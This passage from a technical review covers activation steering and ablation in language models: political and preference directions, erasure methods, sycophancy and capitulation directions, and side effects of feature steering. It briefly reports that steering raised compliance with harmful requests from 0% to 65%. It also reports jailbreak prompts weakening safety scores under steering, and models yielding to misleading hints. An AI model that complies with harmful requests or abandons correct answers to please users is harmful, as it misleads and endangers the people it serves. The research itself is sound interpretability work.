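An experiment could separate these explanations by steering both models along the full direction, with and without the template. The steering strength would have to be the same fraction of the hidden state's length in each model, because equal raw strengths can have different relative effects. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a strength of 60 in one model and 2 in another amounted to the same relative push. If the instruct model resisted only with the template, the format would be responsible. If it resisted in both formats and the base model in neither, Tam's explanation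 would be much stronger.

Answers to forced-choice questionnaires also suggest that political information is not completely cut off from an instruct model's output. Many studies have found that these answers lean left. Tam argues that this may be an artefact of the format, which leaves no room for balance. Open questions do let the model hedge, but if no political information reached the output, its forced answers should not lean consistently to one side. In Zhang's labelling task, steering also changed how the instruct version of Llama 3.1 classified political statements.

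### Base and instruct comparisons for other behaviours

Tam suggests that alignment training may disconnect other values in the same way. The evidence from other behaviours is mixed, and in one well-studied case the training has the opposite effect.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how misleading hints, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, change a model's choice on multiple-choice questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from the right answer to the hinted one in 11 cases, and the instruct version in about 5,950. In the instruct versions of all five model families they tested, subtracting the direction linked to this behaviour restored 7% to 20% of the lost correct answers, compared with less than 5% for a random direction. Alignment training seems to have strengthened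 this direction and its influence on the output.

Gupta and colleagues also avoid two of the weaknesses in Tam's comparison. They gave both versions of each model exactly the same text, and they learned a separate direction for the base model from its own hidden states.

Learning a separate direction matters because alignment training changes some directions much more than others. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested directions for truthfulness and for refusing requests in Llama 3.1 8B. The base model's truthfulness direction steered the instruct model about as well as the instruct model's own. For refusal, the instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Nobody has shown whether partisan directions are more like the truthfulness direction or the refusal direction in this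 respect.

Du and colleagues also tested an intermediate version of the model, trained only on example answers. Its refusal direction made the instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, so most of that change may come from the example answers. Tam attributes the neutral political answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. But comparing only the base model with the finished instruct model can't show which stage is responsible.

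*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the hidden state affects which software tool a model calls more in instruct models than in base models. These results don't refute Tam's account of partisanship, because neither tool choice nor yielding to hints is a political stance. But they make it unlikely that alignment training generally disconnects internal directions from what a model writes.

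## A preference direction that steers choices but can be removed without effect

After Tam ablated the partisan direction, some answers still had a partisan lean, but Tam did not score them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) both steered and ablated a single direction and measured the results. Their direction tracks which tasks a model prefers, not a political stance, but the same methods apply. Adding the direction controlled the model's choices almost completely, but removing it changed almost none of them.

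### A direction learned from choices

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. The tasks came from five public collections and included everyday requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks that task over others. They used a Thurstonian model, which in its standard form treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ:

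P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If two tasks have equal means, the model picks each half the time, and a gap that is large relative to the spreads makes the choice nearly certain.

A ridge probe then predicted the utilities from the hidden state at the token that closes the user's message. At layer 23, its predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.874 with the utilities. The probe also did better than one trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model, especially on topics absent from the training data, so it seems to pick up more than a task's subject.

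Stronger evidence comes from tests that kept the tasks fixed and changed only the instructions. In one test, Gilg and colleagues changed a single sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the model's character either loved or disliked a subject. The task matching that subject ranked first among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. They also scored political statements from opinion surveys. In Gemma, the gap between the scores of liberal and conservative statements was wide when the prompt described a progressive Democrat and almost absent when it described a conservative Republican. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, the gap changed sign between the two roles. The researchers only measured scores in this political test, and their main steering experiments concerned choices between tasks.

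### Steering the choice

The steering prompt lists two tasks. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracted it from those of the other. The added or subtracted vector was at most 6% as long as the average hidden state. At layer 23, reversing the signs changed the probability of choosing a given task by 0.94.

Pushing only one of the tasks cut the effect by about half, to 0.498. When both tasks were harmless, this one-sided push could make the model less likely to choose a task but did little to make it more likely to choose one. An earlier write-up of the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, described the steering effect as weak but statistically significant.

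Steering worked well only between layers 17 and 26 and peaked at layer 23. The effect collapsed above layer 35, even though the model's preferences were still easy to read there. Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 using a sample of 50 pairs and measured the effect on 150 others, but 38 of the 150 included a task from the first sample. They also set the maximum steering strength after looking at the results. The reported figure may therefore be slightly too high, though these choices could hardly produce an effect of this size.

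Steering with the same direction could also make the model choose helpful tasks when the prompt told it to play a sadistic character, whose preferences run partly opposite to the default ones. But the direction affects more than the choice between tasks, since compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65% when Gilg and colleagues applied a push of 5% to all tokens.

In Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even better, with a correlation of 0.946, but steering changed choices by only 0.06 in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Much stronger steering did not increase the effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering along a single direction may be weaker in Qwen because the model sends each token through only some of its many specialised blocks.

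### Removing the direction

Gilg and colleagues ablated the direction by removing it from every token's hidden state at one or more layers of Gemma, then had the model choose again. They ran each pair three times and took the most frequent choice. This choice matched the unmodified model's on 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23, where steering had worked best.

Removing five random directions in the same way lowered agreement to between 75% and 97%. If the choices depended heavily on the learned direction, removing it should have lowered agreement more than removing a random one.

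Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the model computes its choice along many directions. Enough of them remain after it loses the learned one, while removing a random direction can disturb several that it is using. Two of their other experiments fit this account:

- They repeatedly trained a probe on recorded hidden states, removed its direction and trained another. Later probes predicted utilities almost as well as the original on familiar topics, though not on new ones. The second direction also tracked preferences under different personas about as well as the first (a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58).
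- They replaced the entire hidden state at the end of the user's message with the one from a prompt that listed the same tasks in reverse order. This flipped the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases, so that token does carry information that determines the choice.

They also consider a more modest explanation, that removing any single direction from a hidden state of 5,376 numbers is too small a change to matter. This could explain the result for the learned direction, but not why random directions altered up to a quarter of the choices. Removing several learned directions at once would be a better test.

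The size of the effect from removing a random direction is surprising. A random direction typically accounts for about 1/√5,376, or 1.4%, of a hidden state's length, so removing it at one layer is a much smaller change than a steering push of 5%. If Gemma's hidden states have an even smaller component along the preference direction, removing that direction would change them even less. This would explain much of why steering affects choices when removal doesn't, because steering can push the hidden state far along a direction where it normally has almost no component. Gilg and colleagues don't report the sizes of these components with the ablation.

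### What remains after one direction is gone

Researchers who interpret an ablation usually assume that it removed the information in question. Jiang tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered hidden states. Most of the models were small models that Jiang had trained on tasks with exact answers, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string so far contains an odd or even number of ones (its parity).

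The new probes recovered almost all of the original accuracy. For bracket depth in a transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation. For parity in Mamba, which has a different architecture, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old probe's.

Jiang explains this with a hidden state of two numbers. Suppose both are copies of the same fact, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second number. The model's performance collapses if later layers read the first copy and doesn't change if they read the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs y, because y was still available after the ablation.

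A small extension of this example reproduces part of what happened in Gemma. Let y be either −1 or 1, and let the model answer according to the sign of the two numbers' sum. When y is −1, the sum is −2. Adding 3 to the first number makes the sum 1 and reverses the answer, but setting the first number to 0 makes the sum −1 and leaves the answer alone. Steering works and ablation does nothing, although the model uses the first number every time. A null result therefore can't show that a direction is unused. (The example doesn't explain why random directions did more damage.)

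A large effect from removal is stronger evidence about the direction than about the information it carries. If performance collapses when the first number is removed, and random removals of the same size have no effect, later layers were evidently using that number. For an opinion direction, this still wouldn't show that the model's answers depend on political information in general, or rule out that a model trained slightly differently could get the same information from elsewhere.

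Jiang also checks how much the hidden states vary along the probe's direction. In most of Jiang's models, they varied far more along it than along a random direction. In a larger Mamba model trained on ordinary text and then on parity, they varied no more than along a random direction, and removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. Removing many directions from the same model eliminated most of its accuracy. Jiang therefore disregards single-direction ablations when the measured variation along the direction is less than three times that along a random one. The same check on Gemma would show whether its null result is informative.

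### Removing directions until none is left

To remove the information more completely, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, the procedure behind Elazar and colleagues' erasures in BERT. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and remove its direction from the recorded hidden states.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no new probe does better than guessing.
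3. Remove all the collected directions together while the model runs, and measure how well it does the task.
4. Repeat step 3 with the same number of random directions.

If the columns of a matrix U are the k collected directions, made perpendicular to one another and scaled to length one, step 3 is

h′ = h − UUᵀh

With k = 1, this is ordinary ablation. Jiang reports the damage as a share of the accuracy that the model has above guessing:

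relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

A fall from 98% to 60% on a task where guessing gives 50% is a relative drop of 38/48, or 0.79. Step 4 is the random-direction control. Jiang's small models have hidden states of 128 numbers, and the procedure stopped after 100 directions even if probes could still detect the property.

The table shows some of the average relative drops. In the permutation task, the model must track a sequence of reorderings of three objects.

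| Task and model | 32 learned directions | 32 random directions | All learned directions | Equal number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.368 | 0.000 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, transformer | 0.491 | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

The models relied on the collected directions for the parity and permutation tasks, even though removing one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Researchers would normally take such a small drop as a sign that a model doesn't use the information. Removing all the collected directions caused relative drops of 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while removing equal numbers of random directions caused drops of at most 3.9%.

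Mamba's result on parity is the exception, and it varied widely between runs. In one run, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's score to 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the model still did the task as well as before. A null result is much more convincing here because the information was no longer linearly readable at that layer. It might still have been present in a nonlinear form, which this procedure doesn't remove.

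For bracket depth, the procedure always reached its limit of 100 directions. Removing 100 random directions reduced the transformer's performance by 0.586, so the comparison at 32 directions is much clearer. Complete erasure is also harder in larger models. In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, removing 256 directions reduced performance on parity by 0.89 and 0.71, compared with 0.013 and 0.024 for random directions. But performance fell to chance before the limit in only 4 of the 16 tests of pretrained models.

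In an equivalent experiment on political opinions, removing everything that predicts party would also remove much of the information about topic, region and style. A model might then lose its political lean because it no longer represents what the question is about. Removing random directions for comparison would not reveal this, because they carry little information about any particular topic. A better comparison would be to remove the same number of directions learned for something else, such as the topic of a text, and check whether the lean remains.

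### An ablation that made a model give in less often

Removing a single direction can still have a measurable effect. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction linked to giving in when a user objects to a correct answer. They asked eight models trivia questions, objected to the answers with replies such as "That doesn't sound right to me", and recorded whether the model switched to a wrong answer.

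Their direction is the mean difference between the hidden states before the model gave in and those before it held firm. They calculated the difference within each question and then averaged over questions, so that the direction would not simply separate hard questions from easy ones. Before testing its effect, they required it to meet two conditions:

- Its AUC had to be at least 0.70 on questions left out when calculating the direction.
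- The AUC also had to exceed the average from shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations.

The three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters met both conditions, and no smaller model did. Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer in two of these three models and, as a negative control, in a smaller model that had failed the test. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model abandoned for a wrong one.

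| Model | AUC of the direction | Switched to a wrong answer before ablation | Change after ablation, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (failed) | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (passed) | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (passed) | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |

Qwen-7B gave in about a quarter less often. The share of responses in which it declined to answer also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so declining more often doesn't explain the drop. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the direction is causally involved in giving in, but not that it is the whole mechanism, because about three quarters of the behaviour remained.

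They also infer that a direction's AUC predicts whether removing it will matter. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the negative control is not clear-cut. The interval for the small Qwen model includes a fall of 4.8 points, so removing its direction may have had the same effect as in the larger model. Llama's interval excludes an effect of that size. They planned to ablate the 14-billion-parameter model, which would have added a fourth case, but did not do so.

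The most useful additional test would be to remove random directions from Qwen-7B. Gilg and colleagues' results show that a random direction can change more answers than a learned one, and a direction's failure in a different model doesn't rule this out for Qwen-7B. The effect is also small enough for technical details to matter. In a separate check, lower numerical precision alone changed about one in ten labels, so Aamir and Bin Adil ran all their experiments at full precision.

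All of this concerns factual answers, where giving in means replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, but changing a political opinion after an objection can be reasonable. The direction also represents a tendency to yield on any subject, so removing it might make a model defend liberal and conservative positions equally firmly.

### Removing 71 political features

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, ablated directions with political content. They compared the instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on statements with a liberal and a conservative answer. Steering along a mean difference moved Gemma's probability of a liberal answer between nearly 100% and 45%, but Llama's only between 96% and 80%. When steered harder toward the conservative side, Llama mostly refused to answer instead of choosing the conservative answer. They also found 7.3 times as many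 political features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma as in one for Llama, which they think explains why Gemma was more flexible.

Kabir and colleagues tested the explanation in a later version of the study by setting Gemma's 71 most prominent political features to zero. The model had almost never refused before, but it then refused much more often on most topics, typically with a generic safety message. They conclude that a model may refuse because it lacks the concepts to answer from the requested perspective, rather than out of deliberate caution. They acknowledge that the ablation may have damaged the model's ability to follow instructions in some cases.

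That damage could explain more of the result than they acknowledge. They don't report a control that removes 71 non-political features equally active on the same prompts. If removing those caused just as many refusals, the refusals would have little to do with the political content of the original features.

The refusals also don't show whether the features determine which side Gemma takes. To show that, Kabir and colleagues would need to report how the remaining answers divided between liberal and conservative, and whether Gemma still gave the same answers to the same statements. Separating refusals from changed answers can greatly affect the results. In one of Aamir and Bin Adil's comparisons between two kinds of objection, counting withdrawn answers together with wrong ones reversed the result for which kind seemed to have the larger effect on the model.

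The study's first version reports a smaller intervention with a different outcome. Removing one core political feature from the model with more such features shifted its reasoning consistently across related topics, while doing the same in the other model led to more refusals. If both results hold for Gemma, removing a few features changes its political answers and removing many prevents it from answering. Kabir and colleagues could find where the change occurs by removing the 71 features in stages, with equally active non-political features as a control at each stage.

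## Side effects of steering social and political features

After Kabir and colleagues removed 71 features from Gemma, it began to refuse political questions, and they couldn't rule out that they had damaged the model more generally. Ruling this out requires testing everything the intervention was not supposed to change. The standard early example is Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), in which the company ran the same bias and capability tests on every feature it steered.

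### One set of tests for 29 features

Anthropic chose 29 features for this study from the millions of sparse autoencoder features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists the 29 by category. Most concern social bias or politics, such as age stereotypes, left-wing ideology, opposition to abortion and political neutrality, but the list also includes features for Asian food and for refusing requests.

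Anthropic ran four tests on each of 29 features. BBQ measures nine kinds of social stereotyping with multiple-choice questions, and another set of questions covers opinions on abortion and immigration. MMLU covers general knowledge, and PubMedQA covers biomedical research. Anthropic varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. Accuracy on both knowledge tests changed little between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, which was similar for all the features.

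Steering can still have side effects at strengths that knowledge tests show to be safe, though. Durmus et al. asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". At a strength of 5, within the safe range, the model completed the sentence but added an unrequested comment on women in nursing, which MMLU would not detect. At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about elementary school teachers. MMLU would detect this loss of coherence, which is like the one Kim and colleagues saw in their essays.

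### Answers that moved on another issue

Between −5 and 5, the political features mostly did what their labels suggest. Across that range, the feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and the left-wing feature lowered it by 47. (Anthropic writes "percent", but it also calls a fall from 25% to almost zero a 25% decrease, so it evidently means points.)

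Steering the anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while steering the feature Anthropic had picked for immigration changed it by only 3.9. The labels may explain part of this, because Anthropic based them on the texts that activate each feature. The immigration feature responds to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers. An article that rejects this idea might activate the feature as strongly as one that endorses it, so steering may bring up the topic without favouring a side. Something similar could explain why steering the gender bias feature raised BBQ's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%.

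The link between abortion and immigration also appears without steering. Durmus et al. tested this by prompting the model to hold a particular view on abortion, then asking it about both issues.

| View on abortion in the instruction | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
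| Mixed | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

An instruction that mentions only abortion can also change answers on immigration, presumably because the model has learned that people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration. If so, part of the feature's off-target effect may come from a reasonable inference about the speaker. However, the strongest instruction for abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than the milder one, which a simple left–right account doesn't explain.

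### Features for neutrality

Anthropic found that steering toward either of two features, labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to reduce all nine BBQ bias scores. Steering toward the multiple-perspectives feature reduced bias by 17% for age, 7% for disability and about 3% overall, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. Steering toward the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

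A lower bias score may not reflect the side effects of steering. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped output in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated output in fine-tuned models, and aggregate scores did not show the difference. Claude 3 Sonnet is fine-tuned, so it would help to know which answers replaced the stereotyped ones.

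A separate feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50% and anti-immigration answers by 24 percentage points. Anthropic takes 50% to indicate neutrality on abortion, but a model that answered two-option questions at random would also average 50%. Repeating each question with the options in a different order would help distinguish neutrality from random answering, since a model with balanced but stable views should give the same answer each time.

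### Three kinds of specificity

These side effects differ in kind, and a study can easily test for one and miss another. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, divide specificity into three parts:

- **General specificity** means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity** means that properties closely related to the target stay as they were.
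- **Robust specificity** means that those related properties also stay as they were under unusual conditions, such as prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

They measure each one as a change from the unsteered model,

Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

where M is the original model, M′ the steered one and m a score such as accuracy. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included a test of general specificity, two of control specificity and none of robust specificity.

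The omission matters in their own experiments, which steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the safety score on openly harmful requests fell by at most 0.10 from 0.97. When a jailbreak prompt came before the request, the score fell by between 0.19 and 0.30 from 0.55.

In Anthropic's study, the loss of accuracy beyond a strength of 5 is a failure of general specificity, and the change in immigration answers under the anti-abortion feature is a failure of control specificity. The invented quotations Tam reported are also a failure of general specificity, since a model should be able to argue for a party without making up sources. Anthropic did not test robust specificity, which for political opinions would mean checking whether answers on other issues stay the same when the question is asked in another language or with a persona. Gurgurov and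 colleagues' results suggest that they may not, because the same steering made the model lose almost no answers in English but more than half in Turkish.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Anthropic's tests covered few outcomes, so they couldn't show how common side effects are. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. These included empathy, humour, giving examples and refusing borderline requests, but no political stances.

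The steering direction for each behaviour was a mean difference computed from about 50 pairs of prompts. It was applied at five strengths, up to the point where the text began to degenerate, for instance where its surprisal under the unsteered model rose more than 20% above normal. Another model then scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of each score against steering strength gives the size and sign of the effect.

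Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. Much of this came from one pattern, in which steering made answers more elaborate or more terse and many other scores changed as well. Steering a political direction could also change how elaborate the answers are. Some of Kim and colleagues' essays grew longer when steered in a liberal direction, and longer essays probably also contain more examples and explanation.

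Many effects were asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When steering each trait in a pair significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs.

This asymmetry undermines the common practice of predicting side effects from the similarity between two steering directions. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict that steering one behaviour increases a second while steering the second decreases the first. Ordinary cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fitting, depending on the model. The best of several refined versions explained 23%. A low similarity between directions for abortion and immigration would therefore be weak evidence that steering one doesn't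 affect the other.

### How the forecast works

Ong and colleagues' alternative follows the push through the model. They need only ordinary, unsteered text, from which they learn two things. A ridge regression learns a matrix W that predicts the hidden state a few layers after the steering point from the hidden state at that point. A linear probe r_j then learns to predict the score for behaviour j from the later hidden state. The forecast for steering behaviour i is

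predicted effect on j = (W v_i)·r_j

where v_i is the steering direction. Wv_i estimates what the push has become by the later layer, and the dot product estimates how much of it the probe would read as behaviour j.

The layers between the steering point and the probes can make side effects asymmetric, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the directions for behaviours A and B are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), which are perpendicular and so have zero similarity. The layers in between turn v_A into (1, 0.5) and v_B into (−0.5, 1), and the probes are r_A = (1, 0) and r_B = (0, 1). Steering toward A then raises B by 0.5, while steering toward B lowers A by 0.5.

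Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity did nearly as well, at 66% to 75%, and the difference could be due to chance. The forecast was better at ranking all the effects of a steering direction from strongest increase to strongest decrease. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer. It is useful for deciding what to test first, but far too inaccurate to replace the test.

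Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour changed, and much less on which behaviour they steered. This may be relevant to Anthropic's results, in which features for opposition to abortion, political neutrality, left-wing ideology and awareness of discrimination each changed immigration answers by more than 20 points. Claude's answers on immigration may have been easy to change with almost any socially loaded feature. If so, the effect of the anti-abortion feature reveals little about abortion in particular.

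### Political shifts from non-political steering

Steering that has no political aim can also change a model's political answers. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then tested each steered model on a broad set of other behaviours. To measure political views, they used TwinViews, which pairs a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one, and recorded which one the model agreed with.

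Steering against hallucination also changed the share of left-leaning choices, which fell by as much as 25 points in some cases and rose by as much as 28 in others. Steering to stop models from contradicting a text they had been given moved Gemma left and Llama right. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so testing only reasoning would have missed the political shift.

These shifts may not describe opinions that the models would state. Across the steered runs in the main setting, Llama gave no valid answer to about two-thirds of the TwinViews questions, and Gemma to about one-third. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the two answer options instead of the written answers. This sensibly avoids counting formatting errors as political positions, but it assigns a side even when the model would have declined to choose.

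Their summary measure can also hide a political shift. For each intervention, they combine the changes on all the tests outside the target into one number:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Squaring the changes prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out. But if political views shifted by 0.28 and the other 15 tests didn't change, the root mean square would be only 0.07. Anyone interested in opinions needs the separate political result, with its sign.

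### What a random direction does to the outcome

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung and colleagues steered OLMo-3.1-32B toward or away from social events, meaning events that change the relations between characters. As a control, they also steered along a random vector perpendicular to the probe's direction, and this control changes which of the two opposite pushes looks stronger. The table gives the average share of social events per story at one steering strength.

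| Condition | Social events | Change from no steering | Change from random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5% | | |
| Random direction | 32.9% | −6.6 | |
| Toward social events | 56.6% | +17.1 | +23.7 |
| Away from social events | 15.1% | −24.4 | −17.8 |

The drop under the random direction is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval from 1.9 to 11.2 points). Steering away from social events seems to have a stronger effect than steering toward them when both are compared with no steering, but a weaker one when both are compared with the random direction. If any disturbance of this size makes social events rarer, that drop offset part of the effect of steering toward them and added to the effect of steering away.

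That interpretation depends on a single random vector, which Jung and colleagues added but never subtracted. If subtracting it also made social events rarer, general disturbance would be the likely cause. If subtracting it made them more common, the vector itself probably happens to influence social events. Testing several random vectors, each both added and subtracted, would settle this.

Random directions don't always have an effect. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a Qwen model had to answer from one of two documents. It used the second in 51.5% of cases without steering, and steering along the learned direction raised this to 74.7% or lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction kept it between 51.0% and 52.3%. A disturbance may build up more over a whole story than in a single choice, so the control has to use the same task as the experiment.

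Side effects need to be compared with the effects of random directions as much as intended effects do. In a small check, Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed their scores by only about 0.007, far less than the typical side effect. Anthropic reports no results for random directions, so we don't know how much one would have changed Claude's answers on immigration.

### Matching the effect or the disturbance

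Anthropic compared its features over the same range of steering strengths. This favours weak features, because a feature that barely changes its own target will usually change little else. A fairer method is to choose strengths that move each feature's target by the same amount, say 20 points, and then compare the side effects.

When only one range of strengths is available, dividing the side effect by the intended effect gives an approximation. This assumes that both effects grow roughly in proportion to strength, which Ong and colleagues found nearly true within their limits. Claude's anti-abortion feature moved immigration answers by 0.43 points for every point it moved abortion answers. The ratio was 0.50 for switching from the mild instruction for abortion rights to the mild one against abortion, and 0.14 for switching between the two strong instructions. By this measure, steering was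 about as specific as the mild instructions and much less specific than the strong ones.

Such ratios become unreliable when the intended effect is small. In Siu and colleagues' results, one method for reducing social bias had a ratio above 7 in two models, among the best in the study, although no method achieved 20% of the possible improvement in bias. Reporting the intended effect and the side effect alongside the ratio keeps readers from mistaking a high ratio for a large intended effect.

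Some directions can't reach the chosen effect at any usable strength, and a random direction has no target effect to match. In these cases, interventions can instead be compared at equal disturbance of neutral text, which Sadeghi and Becker measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Siu and colleagues used a related safeguard, rejecting any setting with an average divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. But this limit doesn't make the disturbance equal, since one intervention may fall just below it and another near zero. Removing the limit made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled the side effects, so studies with different limits can reach different conclusions about how precise the same method is.

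## Whether a direction moves only the position it is named for

A steering vector can leave a model's general abilities intact and still shift positions other than the intended one, as when Anthropic's anti-abortion feature changed Claude's answers on immigration. It may even strengthen a rival position. For example, steering a model toward utilitarian reasoning may make it use more moral theory of every kind, including theories utilitarians reject. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun introduced the competing-target test to detect such effects on rival positions.

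### Two vectors and two scores

Xu and Sun used two rival moral theories, Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. In the first, an act's rightness depends on whether it follows the right rule, and in the second, on how much welfare results from it. Deceiving a friend may be wrong under both, so the difference often shows only in the reasons a model gives.

They built the vectors from 64 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, they recorded the last token's hidden state after layer 20 under a neutral instruction, which asked only for a decision and its reasons. They recorded it again under an instruction that defined one of the theories and told the model to apply it. The vector for that theory is the average difference between the two states across the dilemmas. A probe trained on the same hidden states gave almost the same direction.

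They then steered the instruct models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B on eight new dilemmas. A larger Qwen model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it applied Kantian reasoning, and separately on how well it applied utilitarian reasoning. Merely naming a theory earned no credit. Two measures follow from these scores:

selectivity = change in the target's score − change in the rival's score

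specificity = target's score under its own vector − target's score under the rival's vector

The first compares two scores under one vector, and the second compares two vectors on one score. Their averages over both theories are equal because the unsteered scores cancel. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or half a point on their six-point rubric. They counted a vector pair as unspecific only if the upper confidence bound on its specificity was below 1/12, which is stronger evidence of unspecificity than failing to find a difference.

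The rival theory's vector is a better control than a random one. Both theory vectors come from an instruction to apply some theory, so they share a component that a random vector lacks. If that component raises the target theory's score, someone comparing the target vector with random vectors would mistake the increase for an effect specific to the target theory. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

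| Invented example | Kantian score | Utilitarian score | Gain on own score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.40 | 0.40 | | |
| Random vector | 0.41 | 0.41 | | |
| Kantian vector | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Kantian instruction | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Utilitarian instruction | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

A researcher who scored only the position each vector is named for would find that the vector raised that position's score by 0.15, while a random vector raised it by 0.01, and would accept both named vectors. The dose-response curve might also be linear, with gains of 0.05 at one third of the strength and 0.10 at two thirds. Yet swapping the two named vectors would change each score by only 0.01.

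On the four dilemmas that Xu and Sun used to develop the test, three settings also passed the target-only criteria, with gains of 0.09 to 0.10, although their specificity was near zero. On the eight new dilemmas, the same settings lowered their target's score by 0.02 to 0.07. Testing on more dilemmas would therefore have shown that these vectors were unreliable, even without the rival's score, but not that they were unspecific.

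### Prompting separated the theories and steering did not

Xu and Sun first ran the test on 8 dilemmas, then repeated it on two further sets of 8 and 16. The table gives the average specificity of the mean-difference vectors at the highest strength in the main experiment and, for comparison, the selectivity of an instruction that just names the theory.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
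|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, first 8 dilemmas | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Steering, next 8 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Steering, last 16 | 0.020 | 0.013 | −0.006 |
| Steering, all 32 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
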